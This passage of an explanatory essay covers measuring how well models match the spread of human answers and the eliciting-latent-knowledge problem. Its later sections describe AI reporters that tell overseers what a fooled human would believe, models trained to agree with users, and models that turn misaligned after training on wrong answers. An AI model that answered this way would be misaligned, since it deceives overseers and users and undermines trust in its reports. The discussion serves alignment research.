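
Baan and colleagues think that a trustworthy system needs both kinds of information, but that one set of probabilities can't express both. They recommend using the model's probabilities for the spread of human answers and estimating the chance of a model error in another way. For example, a separate program could be trained to predict the model's errors, or several models trained in different ways could answer the same question. If all the models predict a 50–50 split, people probably are divided. If half of them predict 100 per cent "yes" and the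 rest 100 per cent "no", the average is the same, but the disagreement between the models shows that their predictions are unreliable.

### How far the measures agree

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, compared several measures of closeness, including some they adapted from satellite image analysis. For each answer, their *soft accuracy* takes the smaller of the raters' share and the model's probability, then adds these up. The prediction of 70, 25 and 5 per cent on the poll has a soft accuracy of 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.90. They interpret this as the proportion of people's answers the model predicted correctly. When raters choose one answer each, soft accuracy is always 1 minus the total variation distance, so it isn't really a new measure, but it is easier to explain.

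Kurniawan and colleagues prove that soft accuracy is never higher than 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common score. The difference can be misleading. If people split 50–50 and a model predicts 20 and 80 per cent, its soft accuracy is 0.70, but the other score is 0.93, which looks nearly perfect. They recommend reporting both scores and emphasising soft accuracy when readers need to understand what the number means.

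A simulation tested how closely the measures agree, using 500 datasets of 1,000 items under each of several conditions. Soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon score had a correlation above 0.9 in every condition. Soft accuracy's correlation with ordinary accuracy against the majority label was much lower, between −0.03 and 0.73. Another measure checks whether the model's answers are most spread out on the items where people's are. It had almost no correlation with any of the others.

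These simulations are only weak evidence about real models, because both the raters' shares and the model's predictions were random, so the correlations describe models whose predictions don't depend on the items. Two measures can also agree closely over a wide range of bad models and still rank two good ones differently. In the poll, for example, Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks the prediction of 70, 25 and 5 per cent as better than 65, 35 and 0, while soft accuracy ranks it as worse.

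Kurniawan and colleagues also compared 14 ways of training models on six real datasets. Two of the simplest did best in most cases. One treats each rater's label as a separate example, and the other trains on the share of raters who chose each label. Both use log loss, and they beat even the methods trained directly to improve the soft measures, possibly because of how those measures behave when there are few raters.

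### What few raters do to the score

Suppose that 60 per cent of a large pool would choose one answer and 40 per cent the other, and a model predicts exactly that. If we ask five people, we can't get a 60–40 split unless exactly three of them choose the first answer, which happens only 35 per cent of the time. In every other case, the perfect model appears to be wrong. Averaged over all possible panels of five, its apparent total variation distance is

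Σ P(k) × |k/5 − 0.6| = 0.166,

where P(k) is the probability that k of the five people choose the first answer, and the sum runs from k = 0 to 5. With 100 raters, the average falls to about 0.04.

Having few raters doesn't just add the same amount to every model's distance. It can also change which model looks best:

| Model's prediction | 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 100 raters | True distance |
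|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (perfect) | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With one rater per item, the order is completely reversed, and the model that always gives the most common answer looks best. With three raters, the perfect model and the one that exaggerates the majority are nearly tied. Training a model to reduce total variation distance on a few labels per item can therefore push it away from the true split.

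Log loss doesn't have this problem, because the perfect model gets the best log loss on average, even with one label per item. KL divergence calculated from a few labels is too high, but by the same average amount for every model, so comparisons remain fair. This is a good reason to use log loss for comparing models on ordinary datasets, and to keep total variation distance for items with many raters.

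Even 100 raters may not be enough for some purposes. On a dataset of only 60–40 questions, with 100 raters each, a perfect model would get a SimBench score of only about 61. The uniform guess is just 0.10 away from the true split on these questions, so the perfect model's apparent error of 0.04 is large in comparison. SimBench mostly avoids this problem by choosing datasets with many participants, but it does include the hundred-rater collection by Nie, Zhou and Bansal. Baan and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know how many raters are enough. The calculation above suggests that the number depends on how divided people are and how small a difference between models we need to detect.

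### Training model judges to match the spread

Because human raters are expensive, researchers increasingly use language models instead. A model judge usually gives one verdict per item, which hides any disagreement people would have had. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained model judges to predict the share of people who would give each verdict. They used pairs of sentences, ratings of news summaries, and comparisons of chatbot answers.

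Their training penalty is a weighted sum of the KL divergence from the raters' shares to the judge's probabilities, with weight α, and the log loss on the majority label, with weight 1 − α. They added the majority label to make training more stable. According to the paper, the resulting judges matched people better than both OpenAI's GPT-4o and judges trained only on majority labels.

However, the added term makes the judge exaggerate the majority, even with unlimited data, unless α is 1. The combined penalty is lowest when the judge's probabilities equal α times the raters' shares plus (1 − α) times the majority label. With α at 0.8, the best possible prediction for the poll is 68, 28 and 4 per cent, while the actual shares are 60, 35 and 5.

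Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried to account for the small number of raters. At each training step, they look within a small distance of the shares in the data for the set of shares that would give the judge the highest penalty, and train on that set instead. This discourages the judge from fitting every chance difference in a particular panel's answers. But the method can't distinguish chance differences from real ones, and the data contain few ratings per item. The sentence pairs had five raters each, and some of the chatbot comparisons had only one.

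### How many people a panel of judges is worth

Another way to get a spread of verdicts is to ask many different models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this on 3,000 items from Nie, Zhou and Bansal's collection. On each item they compared the verdicts of 32 language models with those of 100 people.

To express the result as a number of people, they used the squared distance between two sets of shares, which is the sum of the squared differences. If we draw n raters at random, the expected squared distance between their shares and the pool's is

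(1 − Σ h²) / n.

For the poll, 1 − Σ h² is 0.515, so one random person has an expected squared distance of 0.515 and five people have 0.103. If all 32 judges chose logo A, their squared distance would be 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.05² = 0.285. Dividing 0.515 by 0.285 gives 1.8, so the panel would match people's spread of answers about as closely as 1.8 random people would.

The real panels did a little better than that. They estimated the human shares about as well as 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people would on two sets of sentence pairs, and as well as 3.4 people on questions about which of two explanations is more plausible. A different panel of 32 models matched only 1.5 people when judging whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic. In all four cases, four randomly chosen people would have given a better estimate than 32 models did.

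Adding more judges would hardly help, because averaging removes errors that differ between judges but not the ones they share. On the three sets from Nie, Zhou and Bansal, shared errors accounted for 34 to 44 per cent of the variation in the judges' errors, compared with the 3 per cent or so expected if the errors were unrelated. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three sets.

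These numbers apply when each judge gives a single verdict at a temperature of 0, so the panel could only show disagreement if the models disagreed with each other. A single model that estimated the shares well could do far better. For example, a prediction of 70, 25 and 5 per cent on the poll has a squared distance of 0.02, which is about as close as a sample of 26 people would be on average.

The answer also depends on what is measured. When Li and colleagues measured how varied the judges' errors were, rather than how well the panel matched people, the same panels were equivalent to 4.2–6.5 people. That result also depended on how many human raters they used as the reference. For one set of sentence pairs, it fell from 6.5 to 4.4 when they used five human labels per item instead of 100.

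Choosing judges carefully may be more useful than adding them. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate judges and replaced one or two with judges that made different mistakes. In all eight cases, they found a replacement that made the panel both more accurate and closer to the spread of people's answers, even though the new judges were less accurate individually. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and some of the gain might disappear on new items because they chose and scored the panels on the same ones.

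### The closest model and the most useful one

A model of people is sometimes only a tool for building something else. Engineers who want a robot to work with people often train it with simulated people first, because training with real people is slow and can be dangerous. They usually choose the simulation that behaves most like the people in their data. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, tested whether this choice produces the best robot.

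The researchers built eight models of drivers on a motorway and six models of a person handing over an object. Some followed hand-written rules with settings estimated from real recordings, others learned directly from the recordings, and two of the driver models moved at random. For each model, the researchers trained a simulated car or robot hand to interact with it, then tested that car or hand with all the models for the same task. For these tests, they refitted the models that depended on data to separate recordings.

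They then used each measure of closeness to select a human model, and scored the choice from 0 (the model that produced the best robot) to 1 (the worst). No measure did well in every case. Selecting by average KL divergence over features such as speed and acceleration gave the best model for driving and the worst for handovers. Selecting by *Fréchet distance*, which compares the overall statistics of simulated and real movements, gave the worst handover model in every version they tried. For driving, its score ranged from 0 to 0.85, depending on how they summarised the movements.

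In one test, the other cars followed a standard rule-based model of how drivers keep their distance. A car trained with that kind of driver did worse than cars trained with five of the seven other kinds. Three of those five were learned models that drove badly, crashing in 45 to 63 per cent of simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coping with difficult drivers made the cars more robust. But the random drivers crashed even more often, and cars trained with them performed poorly, so difficulty alone wasn't enough.

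This doesn't contradict the earlier bound on value, which concerns how good a model's own answers are, not what another system learns from interacting with the model. The result also calls for caution, because the researchers tested the cars and robot hands only in simulation, and their overall score for driving gives equal weight to coping with random drivers and with realistic ones. That weighting favours cars trained for unusual behaviour, and tests with real drivers might produce a different ranking. But the comparison with rule-based drivers doesn't depend on the overall score, and even there the best training partner was not the one that matched the test.

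## When reproducing people is the fault

Someone who asks a model for the price of the ball usually wants the price, not a forecast of what people would say. A model that answers "10 cents" 60 per cent of the time fails that person because it copies people well. We can catch this failure by doing the arithmetic, but we might never notice it on a question that nobody can check.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

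In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a model trained on people's answers to questions could learn either to answer honestly, using whatever information it has, or to predict what a person would answer. These two policies give the same answers wherever people are right.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difference with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system chooses actions that lead to good-looking videos. But a video can look good even when a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the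 predictor must have some information about the trick.

To get that information, the engineers add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on the answers of people who watched the videos. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which works out what the predictor's information implies about the diamond and puts that into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

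| What happens in the vault | Person's label | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its stand | "In the room" | "In the room" | "In the room" |
| A thief takes it in full view | "Gone" | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | "In the room" | "In the room" | "Gone" |

The term "human simulator" describes how a reporter arrives at an answer, and doesn't imply that it has a goal of pleasing or deceiving anyone. A program that subtracts $1.00 from $1.10 gives the most popular answer to the puzzle, although it has no goals and contains no description of a person. Similarly, a reporter could process the video much as people do and make the same mistakes. Giving it better goals wouldn't help unless it also used the predictor's information about the fake.

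### How training can favour the human simulator

The argument that training may produce the wrong reporter has four steps:

1. Where people are right, both reporters give the same answers, so they have the same log loss.
2. They differ only where people are mistaken or deceived.
3. On those items the label is the person's wrong answer, which the human simulator predicts and the direct translator does not.
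4. So if people's errors are predictable, the human simulator has the lower loss. If the data contain no errors, the two reporters tie.

The errors have to be predictable because neither reporter can foresee a random slip. Suppose that each question has two possible answers and that people are wrong on one question in a hundred, always for reasons that a model could learn. The human simulator can then bring its loss close to zero. The direct translator can't tell when people will go wrong, so the best it can do is to give the true answer a probability of 99 per cent every time. Its average loss is

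−0.99 log 0.99 − 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.056 nats,

or about 0.08 bits per label.

That penalty is small, but it adds up over many labels. Suppose the direct translator is simpler by 1,000 bits, and training counts a bit of simplicity the same as a bit of loss. Training would still favor the human simulator after about 12,400 labels. Real training doesn't make this exact trade, but the calculation shows why a fixed advantage in simplicity may not be enough as the data grows.

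A high score on held-out human labels can't show whether the reporter has learned to be a direct translator or a human simulator. If people are right on 990 of 1,000 test questions, a perfect direct translator matches 990 labels and a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. If the engineers find and remove the ten questions people got wrong, both score 100 per cent. A slightly lower score can't distinguish the two either, because ordinary mistakes would also lower it.

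### Is predicting people easier to learn?

When the two reporters tie, the result depends on which is easier to learn in training. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that honest answering would be easy to learn, because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to translate. But they also describe a case where translation is the harder task.

Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor has learned these rules and tracks every cell. People in this world can see only how many cells are alive in each large square, and they think in terms of objects that move and collide. To answer a question about an object, the direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up that object. The human simulator needs only a description of how objects behave, which grows more slowly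 than the pattern as objects get larger. For large enough objects, the human simulator could be both simpler and faster, and a training method that penalised complicated or slow reporters would then favour it.

This shows only that the human simulator can be simpler. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any strategy for which they can describe one plausible failure. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its concepts may be close enough to ours that translation is easy. But it also learns a lot from that text about what people say, including their mistakes, and a reporter might use that knowledge to predict their answers.

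The kind of mistakes people make also matters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. If a thousand labels on addition problems contain ten unrelated mistakes, a model that adds correctly is simpler than one that also reproduces all ten. But if people approve whatever answer a user suggests, the rule "agree with the user" is simple and explains many labels. Harris and colleagues expect models to learn systematic errors of this kind.

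Researchers have proposed many ways to make training favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) reports on a contest for such ideas, which received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. But the organisers could describe a possible failure for each of the main approaches.

One group of proposals rewards a reporter for changing its answers when the predictor's internal state changes. A real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same video, so a human simulator gives the same answers about both, while a direct translator tells them apart. But a human simulator could earn the reward by choosing at random among the explanations that fit the video, using the predictor's internal state as its source of randomness.

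Another proposal is to penalise sudden switches in a model's answers when the situation has barely changed. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator then switches from "gone" to "in the room", although the theft is almost the same. But it is hard to define a small change. If the predictor stores its information as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes.

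These failures are hypothetical. They show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but not that the proposals would fail on the models people actually train.

### Training only on answers known to be right

Keeping only the questions that people can answer reliably removes the human simulator's advantage in loss but leaves the two reporters tied, because neither makes errors on those questions.

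Removing every error could also be difficult. Christiano and colleagues consider a dataset of a billion labels, which would need an error rate below one in a billion to contain no mistakes. If 10,000 labels were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be enough. They also suggest finding the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers in doubtful cases, and rechecking or discarding them. If training already favoured honesty, it could tolerate some errors, but nobody knows in advance how many.

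Another way to get correct labels is to ask someone who knows about the trick. A person who operates the vault and tampers with the camera can label the result correctly even if the video fools everyone else. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get those items wrong, but one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could invent would get them right. It would fail only when the AI system found a trick that no person could understand, and nobody could label that case.

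Experiments on training with easy questions give mixed results. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity, on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then tested whether it could recognise correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They also tested several methods that use no labels.

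The researchers then added a remark to each problem saying that a character agreed with one of its two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. In another test, they used statements from a political fact-checking website and asked whether each was correct. Almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched whether the statements were true.

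Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematical solutions with political opinions, such as claims about what governments ought to do. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, which have no correct answer. Every method that lacked true labels for the test material was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics, so we couldn't use such a method to tell whether a question has a correct answer.

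The researchers designed these datasets to be difficult and did not test methods that retrain the whole model. Their results are good evidence that learning from reliable answers in one setting doesn't ensure truthfulness in others. They don't show that the probes had learned to simulate people, because a probe can go wrong by picking up on any prominent feature of the text.

Correct labels can also be at odds with honesty. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests whether models that learned to admit their false answers became more honest in other situations. One experiment used training questions so hard that the model consistently got them wrong. Most of the improvement in honesty disappeared when the model was trained to make admissions based on the true answers, but much of it returned when the admissions were based on what the model itself believed. A model that calls its answer false while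 mistakenly believing it is right is predicting what the person marking the answers will say, rather than being honest.

### Penalising only clearly worse answers

Some of the human simulator's advantage comes from trivial details. People word the same answer in different ways, and a reporter that predicts their wording has a lower log loss than an honest one that doesn't. Christiano and colleagues suggest a more forgiving penalty. For each answer A, the training program generates an alternative A′. A gets a penalty of 1 if a person finds it unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise.

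An honest answer then gets no penalty from people who would only have put it differently or who aren't sure, but it still gets one from people who are confidently wrong. Suppose the hundred people who answered the puzzle now compare "5 cents" with "10 cents". The 60 who said "10 cents" confidently reject "5 cents", the 35 who said "5 cents" confidently reject "10 cents", and the other five don't judge. On average, "5 cents" gets a penalty of 0.60 and "10 cents" a penalty of 0.35, so the new penalty still favours the popular mistake.

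Christiano and colleagues would therefore also train an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong. On the puzzle, the critic could point out that a 10-cent ball makes the total too high. If 50 of the 60 people then withdrew their judgement, the penalty for "5 cents" would fall to 0.10, and the correct answer would win.

If the fake diamond is good enough, the critic might only make people unsure. Training would then penalize neither "gone" nor "in the room", and the reporters would tie again. So the method can stop training from penalizing honest answers, but it needs something else to reward them on questions that people can't settle.

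### Common misconceptions and weak supervisors

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans gave early evidence that language models repeat people's mistakes. They used the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that a model gives because it is likely in the model's training text. They wrote 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, on subjects such as health and law. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, while people were truthful on 94 per cent. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

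We would expect that pattern if larger models had simply become better at predicting what people write. But Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because a version of GPT-3 answered them wrongly, so the scores don't measure how often models repeated falsehoods in ordinary use. The models also predate today's assistants.

Burns and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a strong model learns from a weaker one, with the weak model standing in for people who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model that learned only from a GPT-2-level model's labels recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. For example, if the weak model is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model could reach 90 per cent with correct labels, a strong model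 that reached 75 per cent with the weak model's labels would have recovered half the gap.

This result, called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, shows that training on faulty labels doesn't have to reproduce every fault. Harris and colleagues emphasise that the strong models avoided only some of their teachers' errors. They also report that the strong models did better when they first had some extra training on the subject without labels. This fits the idea that a model corrects errors more easily when it already represents the task clearly.

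Other researchers have proposed several explanations. The student may be able to represent the truth better than its teacher can. A penalty on complicated solutions may keep it from fitting the teacher's mistakes, or training may stop before it has learned them all. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also examines a simple mathematical case with none of these differences between teacher and student, and focuses on how many examples the teacher labels.

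Whatever the explanation, the student has to disagree with its teacher in order to do better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on a result by Charikar and colleagues (2024), which has the form

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε).

Here the misfit measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that is small under favourable conditions. With a teacher error of 0.30, a misfit of 0.10 and an ε of 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.22. A student that copies its teacher exactly has no misfit and keeps all of its teacher's errors. This complements the earlier bound on value, under which a model can outperform the people it learned from by at most its distance from them.

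A weak language model may not be a good substitute for people, though. A strong model is pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict people's typical mistakes much more easily than a small model's. If so, these experiments make the problem look easier than it is.

### Experiments with systematically wrong labels

Researchers can distinguish copying labels from answering correctly by training a model on labels they know are wrong and testing it against the true answers. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) does this with the language model Qwen2.5-7B and school mathematics problems. The researchers divided the problems into two groups and mislabeled one group according to a fixed rule. They tracked training loss separately from accuracy on the original answers. In another version, they fed the model's own answers back into the training labels, so that errors could lead to more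 errors.

Human labels can be systematically wrong without anyone altering them. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), researchers chose a task at which language models are far better than people and recruited five people to label examples. The labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 per cent were correct on the test questions. A method that used no human labels reached 80 per cent, as high as training on the true answers. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. Giving the model examples with human labels worked less well than this method.

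The same method fails when the correct answer depends on someone's taste. The researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. Without labels, it did no better than guessing. The model could have learned the preference only from that person's answers, just as the company could learn which logo people like only from their votes.

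Harris and colleagues tested the simple error of agreeing with the user. They showed Qwen2.5-7B a one-digit addition problem with a proposed answer and trained it to judge whether the answer was correct. It received these rewards:

| Proposed answer | Model calls it correct | Model calls it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

The number s, which represents how easily the evaluator is swayed, varied between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. If all values in that range are equally likely, s averages 1, so a model that always agrees earns the same average reward as one that always judges correctly. Like error-free labels in the vault, these rewards can't distinguish the honest policy from the one that always agrees.

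Models trained in this way were right 51.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 52.6 per cent before training. The original model already agreed with many wrong sums, so the experiment shows that the rewards failed to correct this habit but doesn't show that they caused it.

The researchers then added a description of the evaluator to each problem, stating how easily it was swayed. At test time, they described an evaluator that couldn't be swayed, which the model had never encountered in training. Average accuracy rose to 73.8 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards, accuracy was only 48.4 per cent, so the content of the descriptions mattered. But the method was unreliable, since three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree. It also requires engineers to know how their evaluators go wrong,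 which is easier for invented rewards than for real people.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained to give wrong answers can still identify the right ones. They had the model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five groups. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each group and compared these copies with others trained on correct answers.

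The answers that the trained copies wrote to new questions on the same subject were about as wrong as those in their training data. But when the researchers measured the probabilities that the copies gave to a list of possible answers, the true answer still got the highest probability. A model trained on people's mistakes might likewise keep information that its answers don't show.

The more wrong the training answers were, the less well a probe of the models' internal activity distinguished answers of that kind from the truth. So the models may have lost some of their information about the truth.

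The training also affected answers to unrelated questions. Among the copies trained on mathematics, the share of *misaligned* answers, those showing harmful behaviour, rose from 4 per cent with mildly wrong training answers to over 60 per cent with the most wrong ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the conflict between a model's answers and its beliefs causes this change.

The researchers tested the idea with false versions of 12 recent events that the model had learned about. They created one set of training answers by telling a model to assert the false version and never say it was false, and another by describing a world in which it was true. Training on the second set produced fewer misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 events. For models trained on the first set, misalignment had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly a probe still favoured the true version, after the researchers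 left out one event that didn't fit.

This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two sets of answers also differed in wording and content. None of the wrong answers came from people who believed them. A model told to be wrong may write in a way that suggests lying, and training on its answers could teach that behaviour. Sincere mistakes, such as "10 cents", might have a different effect.

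### Finding the truth behind a wrong answer

If a model can give a wrong answer while keeping information about the right one, it may be possible to read that information directly. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to make systematic errors whenever a question contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise. The researchers could then train a probe only on questions without the name and check whether it found the correct answers to questions with it, as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains.

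They measured accuracy as the chance that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one, which is 50 per cent for random guessing. The model's own answers were less accurate on questions with Bob's name than on questions without it, and the best probe recovered 89 per cent of that difference. For example, if the model's answers were 95 per cent accurate without the name and 55 per cent accurate with it, the probe would be about 91 per cent accurate with it. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75 per cent.

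These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than the vault problem because the models learned from both correct and wrong answers, with a single word indicating which to give. Working out the truth therefore remained useful during training. When people make mistakes without realising it, nothing in the data marks the wrong labels. Canavan and colleagues' later results also show that a probe can fail when something else in the text, such as another person's agreement, stands out more than the truth.

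## Whether people's goals can be inferred from their choices

Another way to do better than the labels is to infer what the labelers were trying to achieve and build a model that pursues the same goal more successfully. Chess players who blunder still want to win, so a program that inferred this goal from their games could pursue it without copying their blunders.

Researchers call this approach *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward, which plays the role of utility, and learns to behave in ways that increase it. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain why researchers often prefer inferring a reward to imitating behaviour. A reward is usually a shorter description of a task than the behaviour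 is, it can carry over to new situations, and a program that pursues it may outperform the people it learned from.

### People as noisy maximisers

The usual assumption is that people choose better answers more often, but not always. The most common version, known as *noisy rationality*, is

h(y|x) = exp(b·u(x,y)) / Σ exp(b·u(x,z)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers z. The number b measures how reliably people choose well. If b is 0, they pick at random, and as b grows they come to choose the best answer every time. Taking logarithms gives the difference in utility between any two answers:

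u(x,y) − u(x,z) = (1/b) ln(h(y|x) / h(z|x)).

For the puzzle with b = 1, the formula gives "10 cents" a utility ln(60/35) = 0.54 higher than "5 cents" and ln(60/5) = 2.48 higher than "something else". The second gap is too large for a scale from 0 to 1. Setting b to 2.48 shrinks both gaps to fit without changing the order of the answers, and the utilities become 1 for "10 cents", 0.78 for "5 cents" and 0 for "something else".

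A model that maximized this utility would answer "10 cents" every time, so it would be right less often than a model that simply copied the raters. The formula assumes that an answer is popular only because people value it, so it treats a common error as a preference.

On a single item, the answer with the highest inferred utility is just the most common answer, so choosing it works for 17 × 6 but not for the puzzle. The method can do more when a single goal, such as winning at chess, has to explain many different choices. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that when people repeatedly make the same mistake, assuming noisy rationality leads to wrong inferences about their goals.

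### Two explanations of the same answers

More data may not solve this, as Christiano shows with what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. Suppose we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He considers the problem wide open, even though nobody has to collect data or predict anything.

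Here are two accounts of people's answers to the puzzle. In the first, all 100 people want the correct answer, but 60 fall for the tempting subtraction and five make some other mistake. In the second, all 100 want to finish quickly and succeed by giving the first answer that comes to mind, which is "10 cents" for 60 of them, "5 cents" for 35 and something else for five.

Both accounts predict the answers as well as possible, with a log loss of 0.824. But the best model differs between them. If people want the correct answer, the model should answer "5 cents" every time. If they want to be finished, it should fill in any answer as fast as it can.

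Christiano therefore regards the model of people's mistakes as the main part of the method, since it determines which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard. We can't tell from predictive accuracy whether that model is right, and perfect accuracy on its own only lets us copy people. He accepts that goal inference works in narrow areas where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

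Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem precise by describing a person as a reward R and a *planner* p. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour, and it includes all of the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Many different pairs give the same result. For someone who answers "10 cents", they include these:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a model should answer for them |
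|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | Does the easy subtraction without checking it | "5 cents" |
| A wrong answer | Aims for the correct answer by mistake, then misses it | Anything except "5 cents" |
| Nothing | Says "10 cents" whatever they want | Anything |
| To say "10 cents" | Always picks what they want most | "10 cents" |
| To avoid saying "10 cents" | Always picks what they want least | Anything except "10 cents" |

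Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and does whatever the person did. Assuming people are fully rational would leave only the fourth row, but that assumption can lead to absurd conclusions. In the discussion under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Armstrong imagines threatening someone with a gun and asking them to report that they are maximally happy. A method that assumes people are rational would conclude that the person enjoys being threatened.

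If there are two possible answers and we have no idea which has the higher reward, a model that picks each half the time could lose half of the available value, and any other policy could lose more.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Several of these explanations look contrived, so a natural response is to prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They then argue as follows:

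1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can be used to generate it, by applying the planner to the reward. This takes only one short extra instruction.
2. A few more short instructions turn the behaviour into a contrived pair, such as a person who wants exactly what they did and always picks what they want most.
3. So the contrived pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.

Reversing someone's inferred goal is even easier. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, the behaviour stays the same. Noisy rationality has the same symmetry, because only the product b·u affects the choices. With b = −1, the puzzle's answers would imply that people value "10 cents" *less* than "5 cents" by 0.54. We avoid that conclusion only by assuming from the start that b is positive.

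Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation we would find reasonable is much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture, and the rest of their case assumes a programming language in which the basic steps are short. But the argument about minus signs needs few assumptions, and is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

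People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few simple ones will be enough to infer people's goals from their choices.

We might assume that people who change their answer to the puzzle after seeing the arithmetic wanted the correct answer all along. Under that assumption, if most of the 60 switched to "5 cents", that would favour the first account over the second. Joshi and colleagues' method for learning from correct demonstrations also relies on a similar assumption, because it starts from a list of possible utilities.

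### How wrong the model of people can be

Any assumption about how people choose will be partly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in that assumption affects the inferred goals.

Their first result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset, and however small an error we allow in the assumed model of people, there is a human policy within that error for which the inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible. But this policy is artificial, since it is constructed by changing people's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. For example, a driver would have to be unusually likely to turn the wheel by precisely 12.31 degrees, but not by 12.32.

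The second result rules out such cases by assuming that people's choices respond smoothly to the reward. Roughly speaking, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under the formal version of this condition,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where the KL divergence is from people's real policy to the assumed one. The constant c measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the reward moves away from its best value. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so better models of people give better guarantees. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks the smoothness condition. Still, in their experiments with small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. Those experiments included data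 from real players.

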